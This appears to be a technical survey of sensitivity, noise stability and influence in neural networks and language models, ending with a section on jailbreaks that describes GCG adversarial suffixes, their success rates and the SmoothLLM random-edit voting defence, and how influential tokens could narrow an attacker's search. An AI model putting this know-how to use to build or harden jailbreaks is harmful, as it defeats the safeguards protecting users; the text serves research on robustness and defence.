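The adversarially trained network is by far the hardest of the three to attack, but a test based on average loss would rank it last. The increase in loss along each row is more informative than the first column. From q = 1 to q = 100, the ordinary network's loss grows sixfold, while the adversarially trained network's barely changes. The adversarially trained network's loss is lower than the ordinary network's by q = 10 and lower than the noise-trained network's by q = 100.

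Random sampling is not enough to measure that increase. With 500 random perturbations per image, the estimate for the ordinary network at q = 1,000 was 1.22. Rice and colleagues obtained 4.99 with a sampler that uses gradients to find high losses.

The table also shows that the worst perturbations are rare. If the measure is 4.99 at q = 1,000 for some image, then perturbations with a loss of 10 or more make up at most (4.99/10)^1000 of the set, or about 10⁻³⁰². A simple restriction can leave a share about this small. For example, limiting each of the 3,072 pixel changes to a particular 80% of its range leaves about 10⁻²⁹⁸ of all perturbations. Random noise will in practice never produce a perturbation with a loss of 10 or more for such an image, but PGD reached an average loss of 18 with 50 steps from each of ten starting points.

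## Learning experiments: sensitivity, noise stability and generalization

Random noise almost never produces the worst perturbations, but measures based on it may still predict how well a network generalizes, meaning how accurate it is on new examples from the same source as its training data. Researchers have claimed that networks with low sensitivity generalize better, that training favours functions with low sensitivity, and that the noise stability and influences of the target function (the function that gives the correct labels) determine how well a network can learn it. None of these claims involves an adversary, so any conclusion about fragility needs a further argument.

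### Sensitivity and the generalization gap

The generalization gap is a network's accuracy on its training data minus its accuracy on new data. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) compared this gap with sensitivity, measured by the Jacobian norm, in thousands of fully connected image classifiers. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of each class probability with respect to each pixel value, and its norm is the square root of the sum of the squared derivatives. When weak Gaussian noise with variance ε is added to every pixel value, the squared change in the class probabilities averages about ε times the squared norm. The Jacobian norm, like total influence, therefore describes the response to random changes.

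On CIFAR-10, Novak and colleagues compared 2,160 networks that fitted their training data perfectly but differed in size, activation function and training procedure. Networks with a lower Jacobian norm tended to have a smaller generalization gap, as they did on the other image datasets. The researchers also compared pairs of networks that differed in one respect. Using correct rather than random labels, adding shifted copies of the training images, using ReLU activations and training in small batches all tended to reduce both the gap and the norm. Because these choices affect both quantities, the comparisons don't establish that lowering the norm itself reduces the gap.

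For very small changes to an image, the Jacobian norm also bounds how far an adversary can move the class probabilities. The ten probabilities sum to 1, so the Jacobian has rank at most nine. The most effective change therefore moves the probabilities by between a third of the norm and the full norm per unit of distance. A random change to a CIFAR-10 image typically moves them by about 1/55 of the norm. If the derivatives were constant up to the decision boundary, the norm would be a good guide to adversarial distance.

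Class probabilities flatten out when a network is confident, so the norm of their gradient with respect to the input can shrink without the decision boundary moving. Suppose a two-class network computes a score z and the logistic function turns z into a probability. The boundary z = 0 is a plane at distance 0.5 from an image. If z rises by 4 per unit of distance, then z = 2 at the image and the slope of the probability is 0.42. Multiplying z by five cuts the slope to 0.0009, a factor of more than 400, but leaves the boundary in place, so the network is exactly as easy to attack as before.

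The norm is also low when the network is confident but wrong. Novak and colleagues found misclassified images with norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones, although the images with the very highest norms were mostly misclassified. Derivatives of the scores before conversion to probabilities predicted test performance less well than derivatives of the probabilities, so the norm probably predicts generalization partly because it reflects confidence.

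Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, made a similar comparison for text. They trained transformers and LSTMs, which read text one token at a time, to classify the sentiment of sentences. They then measured sensitivity by replacing each word in turn with random words and recording how often the predicted label changed. More sensitive models tended to have a larger generalization gap. RoBERTa, a transformer pretrained on a large collection of text, had lower sensitivity and better test accuracy than models trained from scratch, but the pretraining could explain both.

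The correlation disappeared when the random change was Gaussian noise added to the word embeddings instead of word replacement. An evaluator would therefore have reached opposite conclusions about the same models depending on which change they used.

Theory also gives a reason to expect a link between sensitivity and generalization. If no input to a Boolean function has more than s pivotal bits, the function's values on the strings within 2s bit flips of any one string determine all its other values. Bhattamishra and colleagues use this to bound the number of such functions, and so the number of examples needed to learn one. With 40 bits and s = 1, the values on 821 strings determine the function on all trillion or so strings, but with s = 3 the number of values required rises to 4.6 million.

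### Random labels and parities

To see which functions training favours, Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on 1,000 random 40-bit strings with labels chosen by coin toss. Many functions fit such data perfectly, and nothing in the data favours those that are less sensitive on other strings. Both networks became more sensitive during training, but once they had fitted all the labels, the transformers were much less sensitive than the LSTMs.

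The two types also differ in which parities they can learn. A sparse parity is the product of a few of the bits. The product of four bits out of 40 has a total influence of 4, compared with 40 for the product of all the bits. Given 30,000 examples, transformers learned the sparse parity but failed on the full one. LSTMs learned the full parity, but on the sparse one they memorized the training data and did little better than chance on new strings.

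The contrast persisted when both tasks were in one dataset. The first bit of each 30-bit string determined whether the label was the full parity or the parity of four bits. On new strings, transformers almost always got the sparse parities right but did no better than chance on the full ones, while LSTMs did the reverse.

However, a preference for functions with low total influence does not ensure robustness. For both the sparse and the full parity, every input has a bit whose flip changes the output, so a network that learns either perfectly has an adversarial risk of 100% at radius 1.

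In another experiment, the less sensitive function was also the more robust one. Vasudeva and colleagues gave a one-layer attention model artificial texts with two clues to the label: a signature token for each class, and a majority vote among tokens from a larger set. The model relied on whichever clue was less sensitive. This was the signature when it appeared three times and the vote was 3 to 2, and the vote when the signature appeared once and the vote was 12 to 5. If both clues work by majority, an adversary would have to replace two tokens to flip the clue the model relied on in the first case, and four in the second. Flipping the other clue would take one replacement in either case.

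The vote was so insensitive because every text had a clear majority, and replacing a single token could not change the result. A majority of uniformly random bits has no such margin, which is why its total influence is higher than a dictator's.

Evidence from real text is mixed. Bhattamishra and colleagues did not find that transformers ended up less sensitive than LSTMs on sentiment classification. Vasudeva and colleagues added noise to word vectors in two datasets of sentence pairs and found that transformers were less sensitive. Sensitivity was 0.002 for a transformer and 0.15 for an LSTM on one dataset, and 0.03 and 0.09 on the other.

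### Why parity sits at a sharp minimum

A minimum of the loss is sharp if small changes to the parameters greatly increase the loss. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that a transformer computing a highly sensitive function on long inputs is always at a sharp minimum.

1. Attention limits the effect of one flip on any other position to a constant divided by the input length n, unless layer normalization magnifies it. For parity, each flip has to reverse the output, so the magnification is essential.
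2. Apart from logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the parameters, the average squared magnification must be at least I[f]/√n. For parity, it must therefore grow roughly as √n. For a dictator or majority, it need not grow at all.
3. Layer normalization magnifies differences this much only where the spread of a position's values is close to zero, which requires very precisely tuned parameters. A small random change to them usually makes the spread larger, which removes the magnification, and the output stops responding to single flips.

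For a transformer with outputs of ±1, the theorem gives a lower bound on the average squared change in the output after a tiny random change to the parameters. For long enough inputs, the bound is about I[f]/n, minus a term that shrinks exponentially as the transformer gets wider. For parity, I[f]/n is 1, which equals the squared error of always returning 0. For majority, I[f]/n tends to 0 as n grows, so the theorem does not predict a sharp minimum.

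Hahn and Rofin checked this on transformers trained on strings of 4 to 30 bits. Sharpness increased steadily with string length for parity, but was orders of magnitude lower for majority and dictators and barely increased. During training on 25-bit parity, sharpness jumped when the loss fell to zero.

They also tested whether sharpness could explain how transformers label strings they weren't trained on. They trained transformers on 128 to 512 of the 1,024 strings for random 10-bit functions and had them label the rest. The completed functions were less sensitive than the originals. New transformers trained on all 1,024 strings reached flatter minima when fitting the completed functions than when fitting the originals. Vasudeva and colleagues tested the link in the other direction, by penalizing sensitivity in an image transformer. Small random changes to its parameters then altered 40% of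 its predictions, compared with 53% without the penalty.

Hahn and Rofin warn that their results alone have no implications for real-world generalization. A bias towards low sensitivity helps only if the target function also has low sensitivity, and flat minima do not always generalize better. Their theorem also describes the limit of very long inputs, and it concerns the shape of the loss, not how training proceeds.

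Transformers can avoid the difficulty by writing down intermediate results. To compute parity this way, a transformer goes through the string and writes the parity of the bits so far, so each step depends on only two values. Hahn and Rofin found little sharpness even for strings of about 300 bits. But low sensitivity at every step does not make the whole computation robust, because flipping any input bit still reverses the final answer.

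### Noise stability as a limit on learning

The noise stability of the target can also limit learning. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks*, proved such a limit for fully connected networks that learn a balanced Boolean function f by gradient descent. They measure error as half the average squared difference between the network's output and f, so a network that always returns 0 has an error of ½. The theorem adds n irrelevant bits to the n bits of f, and the initial weights must not favour any positions. It also assumes large batches of examples and some random noise in the gradients. For any ρ above ½, it gives

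error ≥ ½ − K·Stab_ρ[f]^(1/4)

Here K is proportional to the number of training steps, the learning rate and the square root of the number of connections. It also grows with the size of the gradients and shrinks as their noise increases.

Parity on n bits has noise stability ρⁿ. For n = 400 and ρ = 0.6, its fourth root is 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. Unless K exceeds about 10²¹, the error stays close to ½, so no feasible amount of training would help. The LSTMs that learned 40-bit parity do not contradict this, because they are not fully connected networks and their inputs had no irrelevant bits.

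The theorem shows that very low noise stability prevents learning, but high stability does not guarantee it. Majority and dictator functions are both stable enough that the theorem does not rule out learning them, so meeting its stability condition does not distinguish a robust target from a fragile one.

### A bit that never varies in training

Abbe and colleagues also connect influence to how a network generalizes when one bit is fixed in the training data but varies at test time. Take a function of four bits that returns x₂x₃ if x₁ = 1 and x₃x₄ if x₁ = −1. Suppose x₂ is 1 in every training example. Then x₂x₃ equals x₃ on all the training data. They hypothesize that the network learns the term with fewer bits, so it would ignore x₂ and return x₃ when x₁ = 1 and x₃x₄ when x₁ = −1.

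Once x₂ varies, the network is wrong exactly when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, which is a quarter of all inputs. Its output there differs from the correct answer by 2, so the squared difference is 4 and the error is ½ × ¼ × 4 = ½. The influence of x₂ is also ½, because flipping it changes the correct answer exactly when x₁ = 1.

The error and the influence are equal for any Boolean function f and any frozen bit k, provided the network learns f with xₖ fixed at 1. The network is then wrong when xₖ = −1 and bit k is pivotal. Whether a bit is pivotal does not depend on its own value, so this happens for a share Infₖ[f]/2 of inputs, and the error is Infₖ[f].

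Other functions fit the same training data. One that returns 0 whenever x₂ = −1 would have an error of ¼, and the target would have none. The result therefore depends on the hypothesis that training favours low-degree terms. Abbe and colleagues proved a version for linear regression and tested the hypothesis on an 11-bit function in which three bits select a group of bits and the output is that group's majority. They froze each of the other eight bits in turn and trained 40 networks of each type. The errors of fully connected networks and transformers closely matched the influence of the frozen bit. A third architecture, MLP-Mixer, had higher errors that followed the same pattern.

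In this setting, the influence of bit k on the target function f also gives the success rate of an attack. The network is always right on inputs with xₖ = 1. An adversary who flips that bit makes it wrong on exactly a share Infₖ[f] of them, which is half in the four-bit example. The bit has zero influence on the network itself, so the network's output stays the same even when the flip changes the correct answer.

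This attack therefore counts only under the definition of an adversarial example that Diochnos favours, which requires the network's answer to be wrong, though it need not have changed. Measuring the network's noise sensitivity would not reveal the problem, and would make the network look safer because it ignores the bit.

### Sensitivity during grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training data early but does badly on new data for a long time, until its test accuracy suddenly rises. Vasudeva and colleagues studied this in a one-layer transformer that learned to add two numbers modulo 113. Its training accuracy had levelled off by about epoch 500 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but its test accuracy stayed low until epoch 9,800. Its sensitivity to small noise in the vectors representing the numbers fell steadily from epoch 3,000 onwards. The fall in sensitivity was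 thus a sign of progress thousands of epochs before test accuracy rose, while the overall size of the weights stayed flat.

The type of perturbation matters here too. Replacing either number with a different one always changes the correct sum, so a transformer that has learned the task perfectly is as sensitive as possible to replaced numbers, even if it is insensitive to small noise in their vectors. A fall in its sensitivity to that noise is not evidence of robustness to an adversary who can change a number.

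Sensitivity can rise as a network improves. On functions of a few bits, Bhattamishra and colleagues found that transformers became more sensitive during training until their sensitivity matched the target function's. Getting closer to the target's sensitivity indicates progress, but for most real tasks that sensitivity is unknown.

In *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026) measured how much single tokens influence language models and used noise stability to speed up grokking. At each training step, they ran the transformer on the input and on a noisy copy, in which each token stayed the same with probability (1 + ρ)/2 and was otherwise replaced by a random token. They multiplied the two probabilities for each possible output, added up the products and subtracted a multiple of the sum from the loss. This rewards the transformer for giving similar answers to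 both inputs and requires one extra forward pass per step.

On addition modulo 113, the number of iterations before the transformer generalized fell by 27%, from about 4,500 to 3,300. The paper calls this a 36% acceleration, which is the corresponding increase in speed. It also reports a speed-up of about 35% for sparse parities with some wrong labels.

For next-token prediction on WikiText-2, a text dataset, the paper reports the gain both as a 75% acceleration and as 75% fewer iterations. These are not the same, since a 75% increase in speed would save only 43% of the iterations.

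Surprisingly, this reward helps with modular addition. At the ρ = 0.25 used, the noise leaves both numbers unchanged only 39% of the time, and when it changes either number, the correct answer usually changes too. The reward therefore favours a stability that the correct solution cannot have. It probably helps by changing the path of training, so the faster generalization is not evidence that the final network is more robust.

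### When the less sensitive function is wrong

A bias towards low sensitivity can also stop a network from learning the right function. *Trapped by Simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a network trained on noisy inputs gives the right answers on clean ones. In the training data, random flips corrupt the input bits, but the labels are still those of the original inputs.

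Suppose a filter blocks a message only if two particular words both occur, and noise flips each word's bit with probability 0.3. If both words appear in the corrupted message, the chance that both were in the original is 0.7², or 49%, so the best guess is to let the message through. The chance is even lower for every other corrupted message, so the best predictor for the noisy data never blocks anything. It has zero sensitivity because no change to a message alters its output, but it misclassifies about a quarter of clean messages.

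Noise usually makes the best predictor less sensitive in this way. Peters and colleagues derive a formula for random functions on many bits. At a flip rate of 0.3, it gives an average total influence of about 0.24n for the best predictor, compared with 0.5n for the target. Parity and the majority of an odd number of bits are exceptions, because the target itself is the best predictor for noisy data. Transformers learned sparse versions of both from noisy inputs.

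Transformers tested on 3,200 random functions of five to eight relevant bits came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy data but usually failed to learn the target function. This alone does not show that a preference for simple functions caused the failure, since a function less sensitive than the target often also fitted the noisy data better. Peters and colleagues therefore built a target that was almost as accurate on noisy data as the best predictor but much more sensitive. Transformers still converged on the less sensitive function.

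Adding a term to the loss that rewarded sensitivity enabled the transformers to learn the target, but only for a narrow range of reward sizes. The paper's abstract describes a penalty on high sensitivity, but the term in the experiments has the opposite sign. The effects required fairly high noise rates, and random functions may not resemble real tasks. Still, the trap experiment shows that a model can learn the wrong function even when it has lower sensitivity and good accuracy on data like its training data.

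Another objection is that simplicity itself causes fragility. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which several features each predicted the label. In one dataset, a straight cut along one coordinate separated the classes, while each of the other coordinates required a boundary with five linear pieces. Scrambling the simplest feature reduced the trained networks to chance, but scrambling all the others had no effect on how well the networks separated the classes. The networks had relied only on the simplest feature, and adding more of the complex features did not change this.

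In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023), Morwani, Batra and colleagues rigorously define simplicity bias and establish it for networks with one hidden layer. They describe networks as favoring simple features even when the more complex ones are more robust. An adversary then only has to alter the feature the network uses. According to *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022), Shah and colleagues regard this bias as a root cause of both adversarial vulnerability and reliance on spurious correlations.

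Shah and colleagues measure simplicity by the number of linear pieces, which is not the same as sensitivity. Suppose one bit always equals the label, and so does each of 101 other bits. A rule that uses only the first bit fails after one flip, while a majority vote of the 101 fails only after 51. Both rules are linear, so the number of pieces does not distinguish them. Over uniformly random inputs, the single-bit rule has the lower total influence, 1 compared with about 8. On the data, however, no single flip changes the majority vote, so it is the less sensitive rule. In a similar situation, Vasudeva and colleagues' one-layer model learned the majority vote rather than the rule based on a single signature token. Whether a bias towards low sensitivity leads to a fragile rule can thus depend on the inputs over which sensitivity is measured.

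### From generalization to adversarial distance

A network that learns its target exactly has the same adversarial distance as the target. This distance is 1 for a sparse parity and averages 4.5 for the majority of 101 bits. Small changes to a photograph's pixels rarely alter the label people would give it, so a network that learned human labelling exactly would be robust to such changes. Real networks still mislabel some inputs, and an adversary searches for those inputs.

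A low error rate on new data only weakly constrains how close the errors are to typical inputs. Kindermans and Staats' curve classifier was accurate on new images but failed on most attacked ones. For uniformly random 10,000-bit inputs, the isoperimetric limit implies that 117 adversarial bit flips per input are always enough to raise a 1% error rate to 50%. Cutting the original error rate to 0.01% raises that number only to about 186. Both numbers are best cases, and far fewer flips can be enough.

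A property that helps generalization can guarantee fragility. The bound on the number of examples is tightest when the maximum sensitivity is 1. By Huang's theorem, the only functions with maximum sensitivity 1 are dictators and their negations. These are easy to learn from few examples, but flipping a single bit is enough to change their output on any input.

Novak and colleagues draw the same distinction. They study average sensitivity and typical generalization, and they describe adversarial examples as a very small, special subset of the data. The correlation they report therefore does not imply that a low Jacobian norm protects against an adversary. To test whether sensitivity itself predicts adversarial distance, one would have to attack networks with the same test accuracy and similar confidence, and compare the results.

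## Measurements inside language models: do a few tokens decide the output?

A language model's output could depend mostly on a few tokens, even when its input contains hundreds. An adversary might then need to change only those few. To look for this dependence, researchers have measured how strongly the output responds to changes at each position, and have masked parts of a prompt to see which combinations of words matter.

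### Ten tokens or 1,024

Haris and colleagues, who used noise stability to speed up grokking, also measured the geometric influence of each token in 256-token inputs to GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma. Tokens are discrete, so the output has no derivative with respect to them. The researchers instead took the gradients of the output with respect to each token's embedding, the vector of numbers that the model first turns the token into, because the output varies smoothly with those numbers.

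They found only 5 to 10 tokens with at least a tenth of the total influence. The first and last tokens were consistently the most influential, and no token had zero influence. They describe this dependence as "junta-like".

Haris and colleagues compare the 5 to 10 tokens with a limit of 1,024, which they attribute to Friedgut's junta theorem, and conclude that the theorem is too loose to explain how these models behave. The comparison doesn't work, because Friedgut's theorem limits the size of a junta that approximates the function, not the number of coordinates with a given share of the influence. The influences add up to the total, so no function can have more than ten tokens with a tenth of it each. In these models the count must be below ten, because ten such tokens would leave nothing for the other 246, all of which had some influence. A limit of 1,024 also rules out nothing for an input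 of 256 tokens.

The measurement still shows how concentrated the influence is. If all 256 tokens had equal influence, each would have about 0.4% of the total. Five tokens with at least a tenth each have at least half of the influence, though they make up only about 2% of the input.

The other half can still matter to an adversary. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of 256 numbers, where five have weight 0.1 each and the other 251 split a total weight of 0.5 equally. Independent noise with standard deviation 1 in the five heavy inputs typically moves the output by 0.22. The same noise in the other 251 moves it by only 0.03, because the small effects mostly cancel. Under random noise, the function therefore looks like a junta on five inputs. But an adversary who shifts each of the 251 light inputs by 1 in the most effective direction moves the output by 0.5, the same amount as shifting each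 of the five heavy inputs by 1.

*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) provides independent evidence for the importance of the first and last tokens. It covers six models from the Falcon, MPT, BLOOM and Qwen2.5 families, with 7 to 176 billion parameters, also at 256 tokens. It measures a token's influence by the length of the gradient of the predicted token's probability with respect to that token's embedding. It describes extra influence near the start and the end (primacy and recency effects), and includes a gradient-free check that blanks out tokens.

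Haris and colleagues relate the first token's strong influence to attention sinks, which are early tokens that receive a lot of attention whatever they contain. Attention cannot be the whole explanation, because in the six-model study an estimate based on attention weights alone put nearly all the influence on the first token and did not match the measured profile.

### Gaussian noise and high-degree weight

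Haris and colleagues argue that noise stability describes the simplicity of a language model better than total influence does. For real-valued inputs, they take X to be a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers and form the noisy copy

Y = ρX + √(1 − ρ²)·Z

where Z is fresh Gaussian noise. Each coordinate of Y is again a standard Gaussian and has correlation ρ with the same coordinate of X. The noise stability is the average of f(X)f(Y), as it is for bits.

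Hermite polynomials replace the parity functions. For a single coordinate, the first three are 1, x and (x² − 1)/√2, and products of such polynomials cover functions of many coordinates. If W_k is the weight of f at degree k, then

Stab_ρ[f] = W₀ + ρW₁ + ρ²W₂ + …

Unlike a bit, a real-valued coordinate can appear squared or to a higher power, so high-degree weight can come from a single coordinate as well as from a combination of many.

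High stability limits the weight at high degrees. Scale f so that its total weight is 1, and let h be the weight at degree T or more. The terms below degree T contribute at most 1 − h to the stability, and the remaining terms contribute at most ρ^T·h. The stability is therefore at most 1 − (1 − ρ^T)h. If it is at least 1 − δ, then

h ≤ δ/(1 − ρ^T)

For example, if ρ = 0.9 and the stability is 0.99, at most 1.3% of the weight lies at degree 15 or more. The proof in the paper's appendix gives the same bound, but the lemma in the main text has a sign error that makes the required degree negative.

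Total influence gives a simpler bound. Total influence equals the average degree, so the weight at degree T or more is at most I[f]/T. Haris and colleagues compared the two bounds on four models, with 256 tokens and T = 15.

| Model | Bound from total influence | Bound from noise stability |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.043 | 0.0157 |
| RoBERTa | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| BERT | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| GPT-2 | 0.003 | 0.0005 |

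Both columns are upper bounds on the same quantity, so the smaller value is closer to the truth. Noise stability gives the smaller value for all four models, but influence does for some other functions. For example, if all the weight is at degree 5, the weight at degree 15 or more is zero, but the influence bound is 0.33 and the stability bound at ρ = 0.9 is 0.52. Stability does better when a small part of the function lies at very high degrees, because that part can greatly raise the average degree but can lower the stability by at most its own weight.

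Bounds like these may also be small because the output hardly varies, which has little to do with tokens. The weight at degree 0 is the square of the average output, which noise does not affect, so a nearly constant output is very stable even if its small variations are erratic. The GPT-2 row suggests that this happened. By the formula I[f]/T, a bound of 0.003 corresponds to an average degree of 0.045. Every part of the function that varies has degree at least 1, so those parts together have at most 4.5% of the weight, and the rest is a constant. Subtracting the average output first would give a more informative bound.

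Even then, a small bound would be no evidence of robustness. All of a dictator's weight is at degree 1.

### A flat profile in RoBERTa

The language experiments of Vasudeva and colleagues seem to contradict the junta-like picture, in which a few tokens decide the output, because their RoBERTa models were almost equally sensitive to noise at every token position. The researchers trained RoBERTa models and LSTMs with the same number of layers on two yes-or-no tasks. One was to decide whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC), and the other was to decide whether two Quora questions are duplicates (QQP). They then added Gaussian noise to one token's embedding at a time and recorded how often the predicted label changed.

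| Model | MRPC | QQP |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| RoBERTa | 0.002 | 0.03 |
| RoBERTa with ReLU attention | 0.001 | 0.02 |

Corrupting each token of a 50-token MRPC example, one at a time, changes an LSTM's label 7.5 times on average and RoBERTa's 0.1 times. The LSTMs were most sensitive to the last tokens they read. They were also more sensitive than RoBERTa before any training, so the architecture accounts for part of the gap.

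Vasudeva and colleagues chose noise over random replacement because a random token can be far from the original. But they scaled the embeddings to variance 1 and used noise with variance 15, so the noise was almost four times as long as the embedding and left little of the token. Weaker noise, with variance 4, led to similar conclusions.

Some of the disagreement arises because the teams measured different things. A derivative reflects any change in the output, but a label changes only when the output crosses a boundary. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of 256 inputs, one with weight 1 and the others with weight 0.01. The heavy input has 28% of the geometric influence. If the score is 4 and the boundary is at 0, noise with standard deviation 1 in the heavy input changes the label only 0.003% of the time, and noise in any other input practically never does, so a plot of label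 changes by position would look flat.

Averaging over texts can also flatten the profile. If each prediction depends on a single word, but that word is in a different place in every text, the average sensitivity is the same at all positions. A flat average therefore does not show that individual predictions depend evenly on many words.

The two studies partly agree about the first token. RoBERTa's input begins with a special marker that collects information from the whole text for the classifier, and Vasudeva and colleagues found that the model was unusually sensitive to this marker. They aligned texts of different lengths at their right-hand ends, so the sensitivity appears in their plots as scattered bumps at early positions. Haris and colleagues used inputs of a fixed length, which would keep the sensitivity at one position.

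The models differed as well. Haris and colleagues studied GPT-2 and Gemma, which are pretrained to predict the next token from the last position, so the last token has a direct route to the output. Vasudeva and colleagues trained their models from scratch to classify sentence pairs.

A model can also have low sensitivity because it has not learned its task. *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (2021) reports a form of block sensitivity estimated with a pretrained RoBERTa and with a BiLSTM, an LSTM that reads text in both directions. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the BiLSTM did no better than chance, and its sensitivity was about 0.5 on every input. On sentiment classification, the two models' estimates correlated at 0.36 on sentences the BiLSTM classified correctly and did not correlate significantly on the others.

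### Masking parts of one prompt

An average over inputs can hide an unusual prompt, as it did with the 20-word spam filter. Hahn and Rofin note that the OR function also has a low average sensitivity, but flipping any bit changes its output when all the bits are 0. An attacker usually cares about a particular request, so an average over other requests may be of little use.

To study a single prompt, one can assign each word or sentence a bit that records whether it is kept or masked. The model's output, such as its score for "positive review", is then a function of those bits and has an ordinary Fourier expansion. With one bit per word, a 300-word prompt has 2³⁰⁰ coefficients, too many to estimate one by one.

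Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use the fact that most of these coefficients are negligible. They run the model on a structured set of masks, which gives them only the sum of the coefficients in each of a few hundred groups. If large coefficients are rare, most groups contain at most one. When a group contains one, shifting the masks by a known pattern either reverses its sign or leaves it unchanged, depending on which words the coefficient involves. After enough shifts, they can use an error-correcting code to identify the words from the signs. A prompt of about 300 words takes 35,328 runs of the model.

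The test measured how well the recovered terms predict the model's output on new random masks. DistilBERT, a small classifier, classified the film reviews, and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters answered the questions in DROP and HotpotQA.

| Task and prompt length | Terms found | Variance explained | Best method without interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 256–511 words | 100 | 76% | 62% |
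| DROP, 256–511 words | 57 | 48% | 44% |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 73 | 63% | 53% |

A hundred terms are a tiny share of the possible ones, but they can involve a hundred or more different words, so this sparsity does not mean that five or ten words decide the output. The recovered terms also leave much of the variance unexplained, including about half of it on DROP, and an adversary could exploit whatever they miss.

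*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that needs about a tenth as many model runs. It uses the fact that large terms are usually nested. When a set of words had one of the largest coefficients, over 80% of the sets formed by dropping one word did too. Decision trees capture nested terms easily, so the researchers fitted trees to the model's outputs on masked prompts and computed the coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set of trees. The coefficients also give the influence of every word in the prompt.

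Studies that break a model's output down into interactions support the finding of sparsity. An interaction can be, for example, an effect that occurs only when several words are all present. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), the strongest 3% of interactions closely reproduced a model's outputs for every possible mask of a prompt. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) reports errors concentrated around zero for several models and datasets, based on 20 inputs. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) found that a few strong interactions dominated the predictions.

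Ten words have 1,024 possible combinations, so 3% of them is still about 31 interactions. Sparse interactions also don't imply a sparse Fourier expansion, since an effect that requires all ten words is one interaction but has 1,024 equal Fourier coefficients.

### What an attacker could do with a few influential tokens

If a model's output depended on only five tokens, an adversary who controlled them could produce any output the model can give by replacing at most those five, however long the prompt. Knowing which tokens matter would also shorten the search for an attack. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a 256-token input allows about 12.9 million single-token replacements, but only about 250,000 of them affect those five positions.

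The adversary may not control those positions, however. The first token is often a marker that the software adds, and a chat model's prompt usually ends with markers too. If the adversary can write only the text between them, the influence of those words would matter more than the peaks at the ends.

A token can also matter even if its derivative is small. The derivative describes the effect of a very small change in the embedding, but replacing a token changes the embedding by a large amount. Many weak tokens can also have a large effect when an adversary changes them together, as in the weighted sum with 251 light inputs.

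Deleting "not" from a question should often change the answer, so a model that responds to the deletion is working correctly. An attacker needs influential words that don't affect the correct answer. Kang and colleagues give an example from a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is moving away from the people on the track. The prompt ended with a remark that pulling the lever might cause strain because "you haven't yet stretched", which, if anything, favours the correct answer of not pulling it. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model answered correctly only 11.8% of the time with the remark and 20.8% of the time without it.

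A flat profile like the one Vasudeva and colleagues found would give an attacker no obvious token to target. Equalizing the weights of some neurons made Raviv and colleagues' malware detectors harder to attack. Language models might benefit from a flat profile in the same way, but low sensitivity to noise in one token does not show that they would, because an adversary can change several tokens at once.

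The removal tests in *SPEX* and *ProxySPEX* come closest to an attack. The researchers use the recovered terms to choose the words whose removal should change the output most, then mask those words and measure the actual change. The words that Butler and colleagues chose changed the output over 20% more than those chosen by a method that ignores interactions. Fourier coefficients can guide a search for damaging changes, but the tests only allow deletions, and they measure how far a score moves in either direction, not whether the model's decision changes.

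Haris et al. and Vasudeva et al. measured how their language models respond to small or random changes, but did not attack the models. None of the experiments described here compared how concentrated influence is with how many tokens an adversary must replace, so it remains unknown whether models with junta-like dependence are easier to attack.

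## Perturbation tests of refusals: what noise reveals about jailbreaks

Researchers who study jailbreaks also run perturbation tests, mostly without referring to influence or noise stability. Some start from a jailbreak prompt that works and measure how often random edits restore the refusal. Others start from a harmful request without a jailbreak and measure how often a harmless change makes the model comply. Determining which models are easiest to jailbreak requires a comparison between models, which neither result provides.

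The effects of random and chosen perturbations can differ widely, as with the majority function with scattered exceptions. This function is almost as noise-stable as plain majority, and a few random bit flips nearly always undo an exception, but flipping one well-chosen bit of any input changes the output. If jailbreaks resemble those exceptions, a model can remain easy to attack even when it refuses plain requests very reliably and random edits break every known jailbreak.

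### Voting over edited copies

Some attacks append an adversarial suffix, a string of characters that a search program has optimized until the model complies. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found that these suffixes are fragile. One attack, GCG, succeeded on 98% of harmful requests to Vicuna and 51% of those to Llama 2, two open models from 2023. Randomly changing 10% of the suffix, or about ten characters, could reduce both rates below 1%.

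SmoothLLM uses this fragility as a defence. It makes several copies of each incoming prompt, changes a share of the characters in each at random, and runs the model on all of them. A separate program checks whether each reply is a jailbreak. If more than half are, the defence returns one of them; otherwise it returns one of the others. The edits can fall anywhere in the prompt because the defence cannot detect whether there is a suffix or where it begins.

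The guarantee rests on an assumption about the suffix. Robey and colleagues call a suffix k-unstable if the jailbreak fails whenever k or more of its characters change and works whenever fewer do. Let α be the probability that an edited copy has at least k changed characters in the suffix. With N copies, the defence succeeds with probability

Σ C(N, t)·αᵗ·(1 − α)^(N−t), summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

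where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N.

The prompts that GCG produced for Llama 2 had 168 characters on average, 95 of them in the suffix. At an edit rate of 10%, SmoothLLM replaces 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix. Suppose k = 8 and the replacements come from an alphabet of 100 characters, so one in a hundred leaves the character unchanged. Then α is 0.78. With ten copies, the defence fails only if six or more still jailbreak the model, which happens about 1% of the time.

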